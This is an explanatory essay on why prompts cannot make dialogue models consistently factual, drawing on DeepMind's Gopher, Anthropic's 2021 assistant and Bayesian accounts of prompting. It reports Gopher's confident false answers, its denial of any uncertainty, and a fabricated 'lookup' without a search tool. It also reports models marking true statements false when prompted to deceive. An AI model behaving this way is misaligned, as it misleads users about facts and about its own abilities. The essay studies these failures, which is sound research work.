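# Why prompting does not yield consistently reliable or factual dialogue models

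## What a prompt does to a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the text so far. A prompt is text that someone places before the model's answer to influence the answer. Companies that run chatbots use prompts to set a tone, a role and a list of things to avoid. A prompt that sets these does not necessarily make the answers true, let alone consistently true.

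In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a prompt they had written to turn Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, into a conversation partner. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) says that the prompt "conditions the model's prior over responses" but "does not result in a ...".

The terms "prior" and "conditioning" come from probability theory. A model's prior over responses is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses before it receives a particular prompt. Conditioning changes those probabilities by changing the text that the model continues. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An answer is factual if its claims are true. A model is reliable if it behaves as its developer wants nearly every time, across repeated runs, different wordings and successive turns of a conversation.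 Rae and colleagues thus claimed that a prompt affects a model's responses but does not guarantee that they will be reliable or factual.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gopher's vocabulary has 32,000 of them. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given all the tokens before it:

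P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". To write an answer, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call this sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs. An operator can instead have the program take the most probable token at every step. The answer then stops varying, but if it is false, the model will give the same false answer on every run.

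This procedure does not check claims against the world. True statements have an advantage only where the training text made them the more likely continuation. The procedure also does not favour answering a question over continuing the text in another plausible way. When Rae and colleagues gave Gopher the bare question "What am I thinking?" three times, it produced a story about lying awake at 12:37 am, a plan to list films after the Golden Globes, and a string of further questions. All three could plausibly follow such a question on the web, the source of much of Gopher's training text.

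Without its prompt, Gopher is a base model, a model trained only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, explains that a base model can already serve as a rough assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, inserts the user's question, and has the model complete the assistant's turn. The model still only predicts text, but the developer has conditioned it, "in the sense of probability distributions", so that a helpful reply is the likely continuation.

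Developers today usually add post-training, which changes the weights so that the model behaves as an assistant. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a post-trained model is still completing the assistant's side of a dialogue. Developers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Much of the appeal of prompts is that a developer can rewrite one in minutes, whereas changing the weights takes more training. But rewriting the prompt doesn't remove anything that training left in the weights.

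### The prompt as evidence

Training text comes in many kinds. An encyclopedia, a forum quarrel, an answer key and a parody will all continue the same question differently, so a program that predicts text well has to pick up from the words so far which kind of text it is continuing. One formula captures this:

P(response | prompt) = Σ_z P(z | prompt) × P(response | z, prompt)

Here z stands for a kind of text, and the sum runs over all the kinds. P(z | prompt) is the share that the model gives to a kind once the prompt is there. P(response | z, prompt) is the probability of the response in text of that kind that begins with this prompt. The shares follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

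P(z | prompt) = P(prompt | z) × P(z) / P(prompt)

A prompt raises the probability of a kind of text if the prompt is more likely to appear in that kind of text than in text overall. For example, a courteous, well-punctuated opening makes a courteous, well-punctuated continuation more likely.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this reading in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 rated "Polish" the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was". On their account, GPT-3 had already learned Curie's nationality in training, and the examples were evidence that the text was of a kind in which a nationality follows a name, as in short biographies.

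Xie and colleagues proved that such predictions approach the best possible ones as the examples accumulate, but only under strong assumptions. The model must fit its training text exactly, and that text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that step between unseen states and emit a token at each step. The training text must also include the kind of text the examples point to, and that kind must differ enough from the others. Xie and colleagues call real training data "messy", and no real model meets these conditions.

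They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text of five kinds. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed to learn when the prompts came from kinds of text that were absent from training. The formula predicts this failure, since a prompt can only redistribute shares among the kinds already learned in training.

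Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to truth in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They hypothesised that training text comes from groups of truthful and untruthful writers with recognisable habits, and that a model can infer from the context which kind of writer produced the text it is continuing. In support, they found that a model's internal activity could be used to predict whether its answer would be truthful before it produced the answer, and that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts also made it more truthful on other topics. If the hypothesis is right, prompting a model with text that reads like the work of a truthful writer should make its answers more truthful.

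### An invented example

How much it should help depends on numbers that nobody can read off a real model, so the ones below are made up. Suppose that training text is of two kinds. Careful text gets 90% of answers right and careless text gets 50% right. Without a prompt, the model gives careful text a share of 30%. The chance of a right answer is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, or 62%.

Now a developer adds a prompt that presents the speaker as a careful expert, and the share of careful text rises to 80%:

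0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, or 82%.

Twenty percentage points is a large gain from a few sentences. By Bayes' rule, the prompt has this effect if it is a little over nine times as likely to occur in careful text as in careless text, which raises the odds of careful text from 3:7 to 4:1.

Each further improvement to the prompt raises accuracy by less. To raise the share of careful text to 99%, a prompt would have to be 231 times as likely in careful text as in careless text, and accuracy would rise only to 89.6%. Even a prompt that left no careless text in the mixture would raise accuracy only to 90%, because careful text is wrong one time in ten.

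| Share of careful text | Right answers, fact in the weights | Right answers, fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no prompt) | 62% | 5% |
| 80% | 82% | 5% |
| 99% | 89.6% | 5% |
| 100% | 90% | 5% |

The last column covers questions about facts that training never put into the weights. Careful and careless text can then only guess, and in the example both guess right 5% of the time. Any mixture of 5% and 5% is 5%, so the prompt changes nothing about accuracy. It does change the style, and a wrong answer now arrives in the measured prose of an expert. A false or unsupported statement presented as fact is what researchers call a hallucination. (The example leaves out abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A prompt can make that likelier too.)

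Marks and colleagues make the same point with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have meant the character to be mistaken, but if the writer believes it too, making the character a chemist would not correct the error. Similarly, they argue, a model portraying a capable assistant is still limited by its own capabilities. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, but this argument does not depend on that.

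### How closely real models follow the formula

The example assumes that the model weighs the prompt exactly as Bayes' rule requires. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how closely base models of up to about 14 billion parameters follow the rule. They inserted a remark, such as a preference for reading social observers, and recorded how much it shifted the odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They then compared this shift with the one Bayes' rule implied, given the model's own probabilities. The two shifts agreed in direction more often than not, and their correlation was higher in larger models, reaching 0.74. But the odds shifted too little in every model. In the largest, a Qwen 2.5 model, the slope of the actual shift against the implied one was 0.48, where 1 would have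 been correct.

With that slope, the prompt in the invented example raises careful text from 30% to about 56% instead of 80%. Accuracy then rises from 62% to 72% instead of 82%.

Other tests find different departures from Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor should not change its forecast, on average, after generating imaginary data and reading it back, since that adds no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reported in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time broke this rule in some settings. When researchers ask for an explicit probability, the error can run in the opposite direction from the one that Imran and colleagues measured. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* that models overreact to biological evidence and that the order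 of the evidence matters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that updating also gets worse over extended interactions.

The formula fits some behaviour closely. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter model up to 128 sample answers typical of one personality and measured how likely it was to continue in the same way. They considered only two kinds of text, answers that match the personality and answers that do not, and let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. However, the task was limited to yes-or-no answers, which is much narrower than open conversation.

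It therefore seems fair to use the formula as a guide to what a prompt can change, but to distrust any exact figure it produces. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the result of Xie and colleagues is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), however, defends Bayesian models as useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. The ceiling in the example depends on very little of the theory, because an average of 90% and 50% cannot exceed 90%, whatever shares the model sets.

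### Factual without being reliable, and the reverse

A prompt may make individual answers more likely to be true and still leave the model unreliable. With the prompt, the invented model answers factually 82% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that ten answers in a row are all correct is 0.82^10, or about 14%, up from below 1% without the prompt. A user who asks ten questions should still expect an error, and even at the ceiling of 90%, the chance of ten correct answers is only about 35%.

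A model can also have one of these qualities without the other. It might always give the short, polite English replies its developer wants, however the question is worded, yet name Sydney as the capital of Australia. That model is reliable in manner, but its answer is false. Another model might make only true statements but be unreliable because one reply in five breaks off the conversation and continues with a blog post. A test of tone or format will miss the false answer, and a test that scores single answers to fixed questions will miss the lapses into blog posts.

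### Manner, instruction and information

Much of the disagreement about whether prompting "works" comes from treating all prompts alike. In the formula, a prompt can change the share of each kind of text or how text of a given kind continues, and these effects differ between prompts.

Some prompts affect the manner of the text a model produces. Telling the model that it is a careful expert makes text that sounds like a careful expert more likely, which improves accuracy to the extent that such text is more often right. The invented example illustrates this effect and the limit on how much it can improve accuracy.

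An instruction asks for a particular behaviour, such as answering in one sentence or admitting doubt. For a base model, an instruction is only more evidence about how the text will continue, since text that opens with a request often goes on to fulfil it. Post-training can make the model far more likely to comply, but some instructions are still harder to carry out than others. "Answer in one sentence" contains everything the model needs, whereas "Do not say anything false" doesn't specify which statements are false. "Say so if you are unsure" helps only if it makes the model more likely to abstain on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

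A prompt can also raise the ceiling on accuracy by supplying information. Suppose the developer of the invented model writes the missing fact into the prompt. Careful and careless text can now both repeat it, and the chance of a right answer to that question might jump from 5% to 95%. This knowledge comes from the developer, and it helps only with questions related to the added text.

Most system prompts combine a persona, formatting instructions and facts. One for a railway company might describe a courteous and precise assistant, ask for times on the 24-hour clock, and state that the last train to the coast leaves at 23:10. The model will probably give the right time if a passenger asks about the last train. If the passenger asks about the first train, which the prompt doesn't mention, the model may make up a time and give it in the same tone and format.

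## DeepMind's Gopher, told that it always tells the truth

Gopher's rambling replies to "What am I thinking?" reflected its training data. Web pages made up 58% of the mix and books another 27%, and little of that text is a conversation with a helpful assistant. Rae and colleagues write that training teaches language models "to reproduce their input distribution, not to engage in conversation". To get a conversation, they wrote a script for the model to continue, without changing its weights, and called the result Dialogue-Prompted Gopher.

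When DeepMind presented Gopher on 8 December 2021, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) wrote in the post *Language modelling at scale* that the prompted model "can sometimes provide surprising coherence". They also listed "the confident propagation of incorrect information" among the failures that persisted across model sizes.

### How the dialogue version worked

The script opens with a short description of two speakers, "User" and "Gopher", followed by thirteen sample exchanges. The researchers wrote both sides of these exchanges. Each turn starts with the speaker's name and a colon. When a real user sends a message, the program adds it in the same format, followed by Gopher's name and a colon, and the model continues from there. The model would otherwise go on to write the user's next message, as the script's pattern suggests, so the program cuts the reply off when the label of the user's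 turn appears or when the reply reaches a maximum length.

Only the prompt turns Gopher into an assistant. It takes up about 800 of the 2,048 tokens that the model can process at once, which leaves about 1,250 for the conversation.

Rae and colleagues chose each token by nucleus sampling with p = 0.8. The program keeps only the most probable next tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 80%. It then rescales their probabilities to total 100% and draws one token. For example, if three names have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, and many others share the last 20%, the program keeps the three names, and their chances become 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

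Nucleus sampling removes unlikely words that would derail a sentence, but it does not favour true ones. If the top name in the example is wrong and the right one is discarded, the chance of that wrong answer rises from 50% to 62.5%.

### What the prompt contains

The description introduces a "highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI assistant" that is "respectful, polite and inclusive" and "knows a lot, and always tells the truth". In the last sample exchange, the user asks how clever Gopher is, and the scripted answer begins "I'm a genius!"

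The assistant holds back in several exchanges. It declines to compare Joe Biden with the previous president, refers a question about a tingling leg to a doctor, asks the user to rephrase a string of random letters, and asks about the user's interests before guessing whom they might want to marry. None of these exchanges involves a fact that the assistant might be expected to know but doesn't. When the user asks for facts (the president, the vice-president, the French Revolution, a rearranged equation, the Large Hadron Collider), the scripted answer is always right. The closest the assistant comes to expressing doubt is "If I understand correctly", which introduces a correct statement about the collider. So the model had examples of answering and deflecting, but none of saying that it did not know.

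The prompt describes the assistant as always truthful, but at least one of the assistant's scripted lines is not true of Gopher. The assistant says it "was trained not to have opinions" on politics, whereas DeepMind had trained the model only to predict text. It also says that its creators paid special attention to avoiding gender bias. Rae and colleagues did measure such bias, and found that the model associated "receptionist" with women and "carpenter" with men, but they explored no remedies for it in that work.

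The prompt also supplies some knowledge. DeepMind collected Gopher's training text in 2020, with the copy of Wikipedia dating from October and the web pages from November. Biden took office in January 2021, so the model could describe his swearing-in as a past event only because the researchers had written it into the prompt.

### What the prompted model answered

In one published transcript of four questions, the user asked whether Gopher could "confidently" name the winner of the Women's US Open in 2021, and it replied that Naomi Osaka had won. Emma Raducanu won that tournament in September 2021, ten months after DeepMind had finished gathering the web pages, so the result could not have been in the training data. The prompt did not mention it either. Osaka had won in 2020, so her name was a reasonable guess based on the training text, but an assistant that always told the truth would have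 said that it did not know.

Missing data does not explain the next two answers. Gopher said that South America had no French-speaking countries. Rae and colleagues expected it to mention French Guiana, but this is arguable, since French Guiana is an overseas department of France and not a country. Gopher also gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2. The correct value is 0, and the identity is so famous that a large collection of web pages and books must contain it many times. The formula may not have reached the model intact, because Gopher's tokenizer converts superscripts to ordinary characters, and Rae and colleagues do not report how the user typed it. When the user finally asked whether Gopher had any uncertainty about its answers so far, it answered "No."

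The user's wording probably contributed, because asking for confidence makes a confident reply more likely. Each confident reply then became part of the text the model continued.

Other transcripts mix impressive recall with mistakes. In a conversation about general relativity, Gopher correctly described the Schwarzschild metric and named flat spacetime as Minkowski space, then gave 15 × 7 as 5. It also said that the Bardeen metric describes a charged, spinning black hole, but that is the Kerr–Newman metric. A reader without a physics degree would notice only the multiplication error. Elsewhere, Gopher said that a Tyrannosaurus weighed up to 10 tons, that this was about three times the weight of a poodle, and, a moment later, that a poodle weighs no more than 22 pounds.

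Gopher sometimes said it was unsure, even though the prompt contains no example of this. In a conversation about Prague, it said it was "not sure" about the history of the castle and offered to look it up. When the user accepted, Gopher produced a paragraph of history, although it had no search tool. People who offer to look something up usually return with an answer, and the model continued the text in the same way. The answer placed a King Ferdinand V in the 16th century, though the Bohemian king of that name reigned in the 19th. Gopher also expressed doubt about who the first president was and offered to look it up, then correctly named Václav Havel. Yet it expressed no doubt about a tennis match that took place after its training data ended.

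Two of the transcripts follow almost the same script, so comparing them is a small test of reliability. When the user asks for the technical name for single-cell organisms, Gopher answers "prokaryotes" in one transcript, which is wrong because many single-cell organisms, such as yeast, are eukaryotes. In the other it answers "unicellular organisms", which is right. When asked for a rhyming poem about AI, Gopher once writes a long, mostly unrhymed poem and another time replies that it would prefer to sing a song.

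Rae and colleagues chose these conversations for display and offer only an anecdotal estimate that successes and failures were both common, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. Gopher's scores on standard tests give some idea of its factual knowledge. With 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt, it correctly answered 57.1% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and 28.2% of those in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Those prompts were nothing like the dialogue script, and another format might have raised these scores somewhat. But a model with scores like these could not have matched the description in its dialogue prompt.

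### Describing a truthful character

Gopher's program never checks an answer against the facts, so nothing in it could enforce a rule about telling the truth. The phrase "always tells the truth" makes some continuations more likely than others, just as the gibberish and the tingling leg do.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a dialogue prompt works like the opening of a play. It describes a character, here one who always tells the truth, and gives some sample lines, and the model continues with what such a character might plausibly say next. Asked for the capital of France, the model can stay in character by answering "Paris", a fact that appears many times in its training text. For other questions, it has to write a well-informed character's lines without having the information.

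Shanahan and colleagues give an example that closely matches the tennis question. Suppose a model was trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and it names France, the 2018 winner, as world champions. A helpful and knowledgeable person would know the right answer or admit to not knowing. But they point out that the model's answer is still what we should expect from a program playing such a person "from the standpoint of 2018". On this reading, Gopher was playing a tennis expert from the standpoint of 2020.

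They also distinguish three ways a model can produce a falsehood: it may make something up, it may play a truthful character while its weights contain wrong or outdated information, or it may play a character who deceives. They propose generating the answer many times to tell these apart. Invented answers will vary widely in meaning, while an error stored in the weights will recur in much the same form. Deception may also look stable, but it tends to show when the same question comes up in different contexts, because a deceiver has to adapt to what each listener knows. If Gopher had named Osaka in nearly every run, that would suggest outdated information, whereas a different product for 15 × 7 each time would suggest invention. Rae and colleagues published one run of each, so we can't tell which explanation applies to these examples.

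Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the actor metaphor. An actor settles on one character before the play begins, whereas a language model keeps a range of characters open, weighted by how well they fit the text so far. They give the example of twenty questions, in which a model that has "thought of" an object and answered questions about it will sometimes name a different object when the user regenerates the final reply, because it never settled on one. Gopher's prompt likewise never fixed a single expert on cell biology, so one run of the same questions could produce a better expert than another.

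Researchers who work with base models assume this in their methods. For instance, in an experiment on traits such as malice and flattery, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaced the usual system prompt with a third-person description of a man called Alex and had the model continue the text.

### When praise resembles fiction

If the sentence about truth is a description, its effect depends on the text that usually appears with such descriptions in the training data. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a LessWrong essay, Cleo Nardo (2023) argues that describing a character as smart and honest normally helps, but only as long as characters described that way really are right more often than others. Nardo's example of an excessive description is Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000 and unlimited computing power. No truthful narrator would describe anyone that way, so the description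 is evidence that the text is fiction. In fiction, characters described as geniuses often make stupid mistakes because the plot depends on those mistakes.

The invented example from the previous section can put numbers on this. There, a description of a careful expert raised the odds of careful text to 4:1 and accuracy to 82%. Suppose that the developer now adds a boast, and that boasts are half as common in careful text as in careless text. The odds fall to 2:1, and accuracy becomes

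2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

The developer has added praise and lost five percentage points. Adding an opening line that declares the following story entirely true doesn't reliably restore them. Nardo observes that this line is also part of the text, and that unreliable narrators write such lines too.

Gopher's prompt is much more restrained than the description of Jane, and its first lines would suit a sober product demonstration. But the last scripted answer before the real conversation includes "I'm a genius!", which sounds like a comic character's line. At least one human reader associated the prompt with fiction. The blog post *A prompt to condition a Positronic Brain to follow the Three Laws* recounts that the sentence about always telling the truth immediately brought to mind Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and it rewrites the prompt as one of them. Whether the boast made Gopher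 less accurate is unknown, because neither Rae and colleagues nor Nardo's essay reports a comparison of the model with and without it.

The essay takes its title from a bolder claim, that describing a character with some trait makes it easier to bring out a character with the opposite trait. Texts that state a rule often show someone breaking it, and liars also claim to be honest. Nardo conjectured that long conversations would drift towards the opposite character, because a single lie permanently exposes a character who is only pretending to be honest, while honest replies can't rule out that it is pretending. Nardo cited as evidence conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again.

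Bayes' rule does not support the conjecture in this strong form. Suppose the prompt leaves a 10% probability that the character is only pretending to be honest. If the model follows the rule exactly and the user's messages add no evidence, a pretender will reveal itself in at most 10% of conversations, however long they last. In the others, every honest reply slightly lowers the probability of a pretender, because a pretender might have lied at that point. The weaker claim still holds, that a description of honesty does not remove dishonest characters from the mixture.

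### Would a post-trained model treat the sentence as an instruction?

Gopher was a base model, whereas nearly all of today's assistants have been through post-training. One could reasonably object that post-trained models have learned to obey their system prompts, so "always tell the truth" now works as an order. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and called the effect of fine-tuning on it "unclear". *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) has since reported evidence of a real difference, finding that some post-trained models, but not base models, can recognise text they generated themselves.

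An experiment in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) bears directly on the objection. Seven post-trained models marked statements as true or false under three prompts. One prompt told the model that it was an honest assistant and "must always be truthful", one was neutral, and one told it that it was dishonest and must always deceive. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CounterFact, a set of statements about general facts.

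| Model | Neutral | Told to be truthful | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 75.9 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.6 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.7 | 66.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3 | 80.4 | 43.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.2 | 62.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 57.3 |

The objection is right about obedience. Five of the seven models scored far lower when the prompt told them to deceive, and a model that falls well below 50%, as Llama 3.1 8B did, must be recognizing many true statements and marking them false. But when the prompt told the models to be truthful, the mean change was only 0.04 points. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, gained six points, which is not trivial, while the smallest lost four. A model can deceive by reversing the answers it would otherwise give, but to be right more often, it has to find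 better answers. The test covered only one-word answers from models of up to 70 billion parameters, so gains could be larger in other settings.

Evidence also suggests that models still treat a description in a system prompt as a role to play after post-training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The model took on the identities in every test. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether it represented a statement as true. Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. The study tested characters with outdated beliefs rather than unusually truthful ones, so the result applies to Gopher's prompt only by analogy. Still, if a prompt can make a model talk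 like Darwin while barely changing what it represents as true, a prompt can presumably make it talk like an expert in the same way.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether "role" is the right word for a modern assistant. In an exchange described in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Anthropic's model Claude does not play the assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic replied that the same model will also complete lines for John F. Kennedy, and asked what makes the two cases different. The essay sides partly with Chalmers. A model that takes itself to be an AI assistant will encounter users and computer tools consistent with being one, while a model that takes itself to be Kennedy will soon run into contradictions. That may well make the assistant a more stable character, but stability would not have given Gopher the fact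 it needed about who won the US Open.

### What the prompt did achieve

The prompt worked much better at keeping responses polite. Rae and colleagues trained six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion. When they gave the unprompted models toxic sentences from the web to continue, the larger models produced more toxic continuations because they were better at matching the tone of the input. This effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters.

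The researchers took 2,000 questions from the same collection of web sentences, 500 from each of four bands of toxicity. They put each question to the prompted dialogue models as a user's message and sampled 25 replies from each model. Perspective API, an automatic classifier that estimates how rude or disrespectful a comment is, scored the replies. Toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards it tended to fall slightly, except on the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at taking the prompt into account, including its request for respect and politeness. Researchers at Anthropic independently found the same pattern in their own prompted model.

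The comparison is imperfect because the unprompted models continued sentences while the prompted ones answered questions. The classifier also has known flaws, such as rating harmless mentions of some social groups as toxic. Even so, a prompt of a few hundred words seems to have stopped a trend that held across a more than six-thousandfold range of model sizes. Prompting is well suited to politeness because a model can reply politely to any question without knowing any particular fact. However, the improvement was not dependable, and adversarial questions still drew offensive replies from the prompted model.

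### Training on dialogues did no better

Rae and colleagues also fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and named the result Dialogue-Tuned Gopher. They found the dialogue by searching their web pages for text in the style of an interview transcript, with at least six consecutive paragraphs alternating strictly between two labelled speakers.

At each turn of a conversation, human raters saw a reply from the prompted version and one from the fine-tuned version, and chose the one they preferred. Whatever they chose, the conversation continued with the reply from the same version each time. Which version this was matters because a model may do better when the earlier replies are its own. In 1,400 ratings, the raters chose the fine-tuned version 50% ± 4% of the time when the prompted version's replies continued the conversation, and 49% ± 4% of the time when the fine-tuned version's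 did. (The body of the paper gives the margin as 0.04%, which must be a misprint, since so small a margin would require about six million ratings.) The result surprised the researchers, who had expected training to help.

This tie supports only limited conclusions. Both versions received the full dialogue prompt, so the experiment tested whether training adds anything to prompting, not whether it can replace it. Raters chose the reply they preferred, which was not necessarily the more truthful one. The margin of error of four percentage points could also hide a small advantage for either version.

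Subject to those limits, the result suggests that the prompt is not the only problem. Rae and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher on 5 billion tokens of real dialogue, and raters liked the replies no better. This is probably because the fine-tuning still trained the model to predict what people write. People misremember, guess and boast in web interviews as they do elsewhere, so a model that imitates them more closely learns the form of an interview without learning which answers are true. Training can instead reward answers for being correct or supported by evidence. DeepMind later tried this with GopherCite, a version of Gopher trained to back its answers with quoted passages.

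## Anthropic's 2021 assistant, and prompted models compared with trained ones

In December 2021, the month DeepMind presented Gopher, Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), which described its own attempt to turn base models into assistants with a prompt. The researchers wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, which is how they defined "aligned". They tried prompting first because it was the simplest method. They found it a workable baseline whose benefits grew with model size, but they did not expect it to produce fully aligned behaviour.

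Two of the researchers wrote the prompt, a set of fourteen invented conversations in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote it before building any of their tests, so they could not have fitted the wording to the questions. The prompt is 4,600 words long and took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could process at once. Anthropic tried it on base models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

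### What the prompt improved

For the main test, the researchers wrote about 200 comparisons, with roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. Each comparison has a question, a better reply and a worse one. The model does not write an answer. Instead, the program calculates how much the question q raises the probability of each reply a:

score = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

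The model gets the comparison right if the better reply has the higher score. Dividing by P(a) matters because a long reply has a low probability simply from having many tokens.

Larger models were somewhat more accurate even without the prompt. Adding the prompt raised accuracy and made it increase faster with model size. Askell and colleagues plot these gains as curves without stating figures, and call the effect "modest when measured against the overall goal of alignment". The prompt also improved harmlessness, although none of its fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

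The models scored highest on honesty. Askell and colleagues found this "a bit ironic", because the same models "certainly do fabricate information" when people question them in open conversation. The format of the test probably explains much of the gap. The model only has to rate an honest reply that someone has already written above another one, while in conversation it has to produce the fact or the admission of ignorance itself. The researchers add that whether a reply is honest depends on what the speaker knows, which their test ignored. For example, "I don't know" is honest only from a model that lacks the fact, but the test marks the same reply as better whether or not the model has it.

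They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions, such as those about what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Its creators chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. In the version Anthropic used, the model chooses among several answers, only one of which is true. Larger base models tend to do worse on TruthfulQA, presumably because they have learned the misconceptions better. According to *TruthfulQA* (2021), Anthropic's models followed this pattern without the prompt. When the researchers trained the prompt's effect into the weights, by a method explained below, the largest models improved slightly and the trend seemed to reverse.

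In a footnote, Askell and colleagues report that a prompt made of TruthfulQA examples improved the scores "much more than our prompt". They infer that the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are not a hard problem on their own. One possible explanation is that a prompt serves as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Training text about watermelon seeds probably includes both the myth and the correction. A few questions about common misconceptions, answered truthfully, are much stronger evidence that the text corrects myths than the fourteen polite conversations in their own prompt. But the better prompt came from the test itself, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

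Anthropic's results on toxicity matched those of Rae and colleagues. The researchers gave the models 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and sampled 25 continuations of each. When there was no prompt, an automatic classifier rated larger models' continuations as more toxic. The prompt lowered toxicity, and on the toxic openings the reduction was greater in larger models. However, the unprompted models saw only the opening, while the prompted models saw it inside a user's request for a non-toxic ending, followed by the start of a reply that promised a "non-harmful completion". Some of the improvement may therefore come from this request and not from the fourteen conversations in the prompt.

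The prompt also did little harm to the performance of large models. On two tests of writing Python code, it lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The assistant's reply in these tests begins with the line "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct". The model had tested nothing, and the code that followed still often failed. The line may still have helped, because such a statement is more likely to precede working code than broken code.

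The prompt also did not make scores more consistent across different text layouts on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores depend heavily on spacing, punctuation and other details of layout, which changed them far more than the prompt did.

### Six thousand human choices

Askell and colleagues also hired contractors to talk with two models at a time and choose the more helpful and honest reply, collecting about 6,000 choices. The prompted 52-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 200-million-parameter model 84% of the time, but the 13-billion-parameter model only 55% of the time. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were so close and suspected that the contractors, who had only brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly, could not tell them apart. If so, the contractors probably missed many plausible false statements too.

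According to the paper's summary, people significantly prefer prompted models, but this experiment included no unprompted ones. The researchers left them out because a base model would probably not keep to a conversational format. The closest comparison is between the full prompt of fourteen conversations and a short prompt of one. Models with the short prompt won 47% of the time at 52 billion parameters and 44% at 13 billion, so most of the full prompt's 4,600 words had little effect on people's choices beyond that of the first conversation.

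### Why Anthropic expected prompts to fall short

Askell and colleagues worried that a prompt might only teach a model to imitate "some interpolation of the training distribution", meaning a blend of the kinds of text it had learned from. Such a model would do no better than the best of that text. Likewise, in the invented example earlier, no mixture of careful and careless text could exceed 90% accuracy.

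Anthropic's researchers were particularly concerned about what a model says about itself. An honest assistant should be accurate about its own abilities, but a base model's training data contains almost nothing about them. The data does include a great deal of writing by modest, honest people, so the model can present an "honest-seeming facade" and still imply, for instance, that it can book a flight. Gopher's offer to look up the history of Prague Castle fits this description, because it had no search tool.

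One objection to Askell and colleagues' claim, which they present as a concern rather than a proof, is that a blend can be better than any of its parts. A model that combines a chemist's facts with a teacher's clarity might explain chemistry better than either person would. The objection may well hold for style and for combining skills, but it is much weaker for individual facts, which a blend cannot supply if none of its parts contains them.

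### Training a prompt into the weights

A long prompt takes up space and uses computing power in every conversation. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original model behaves with it. The training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

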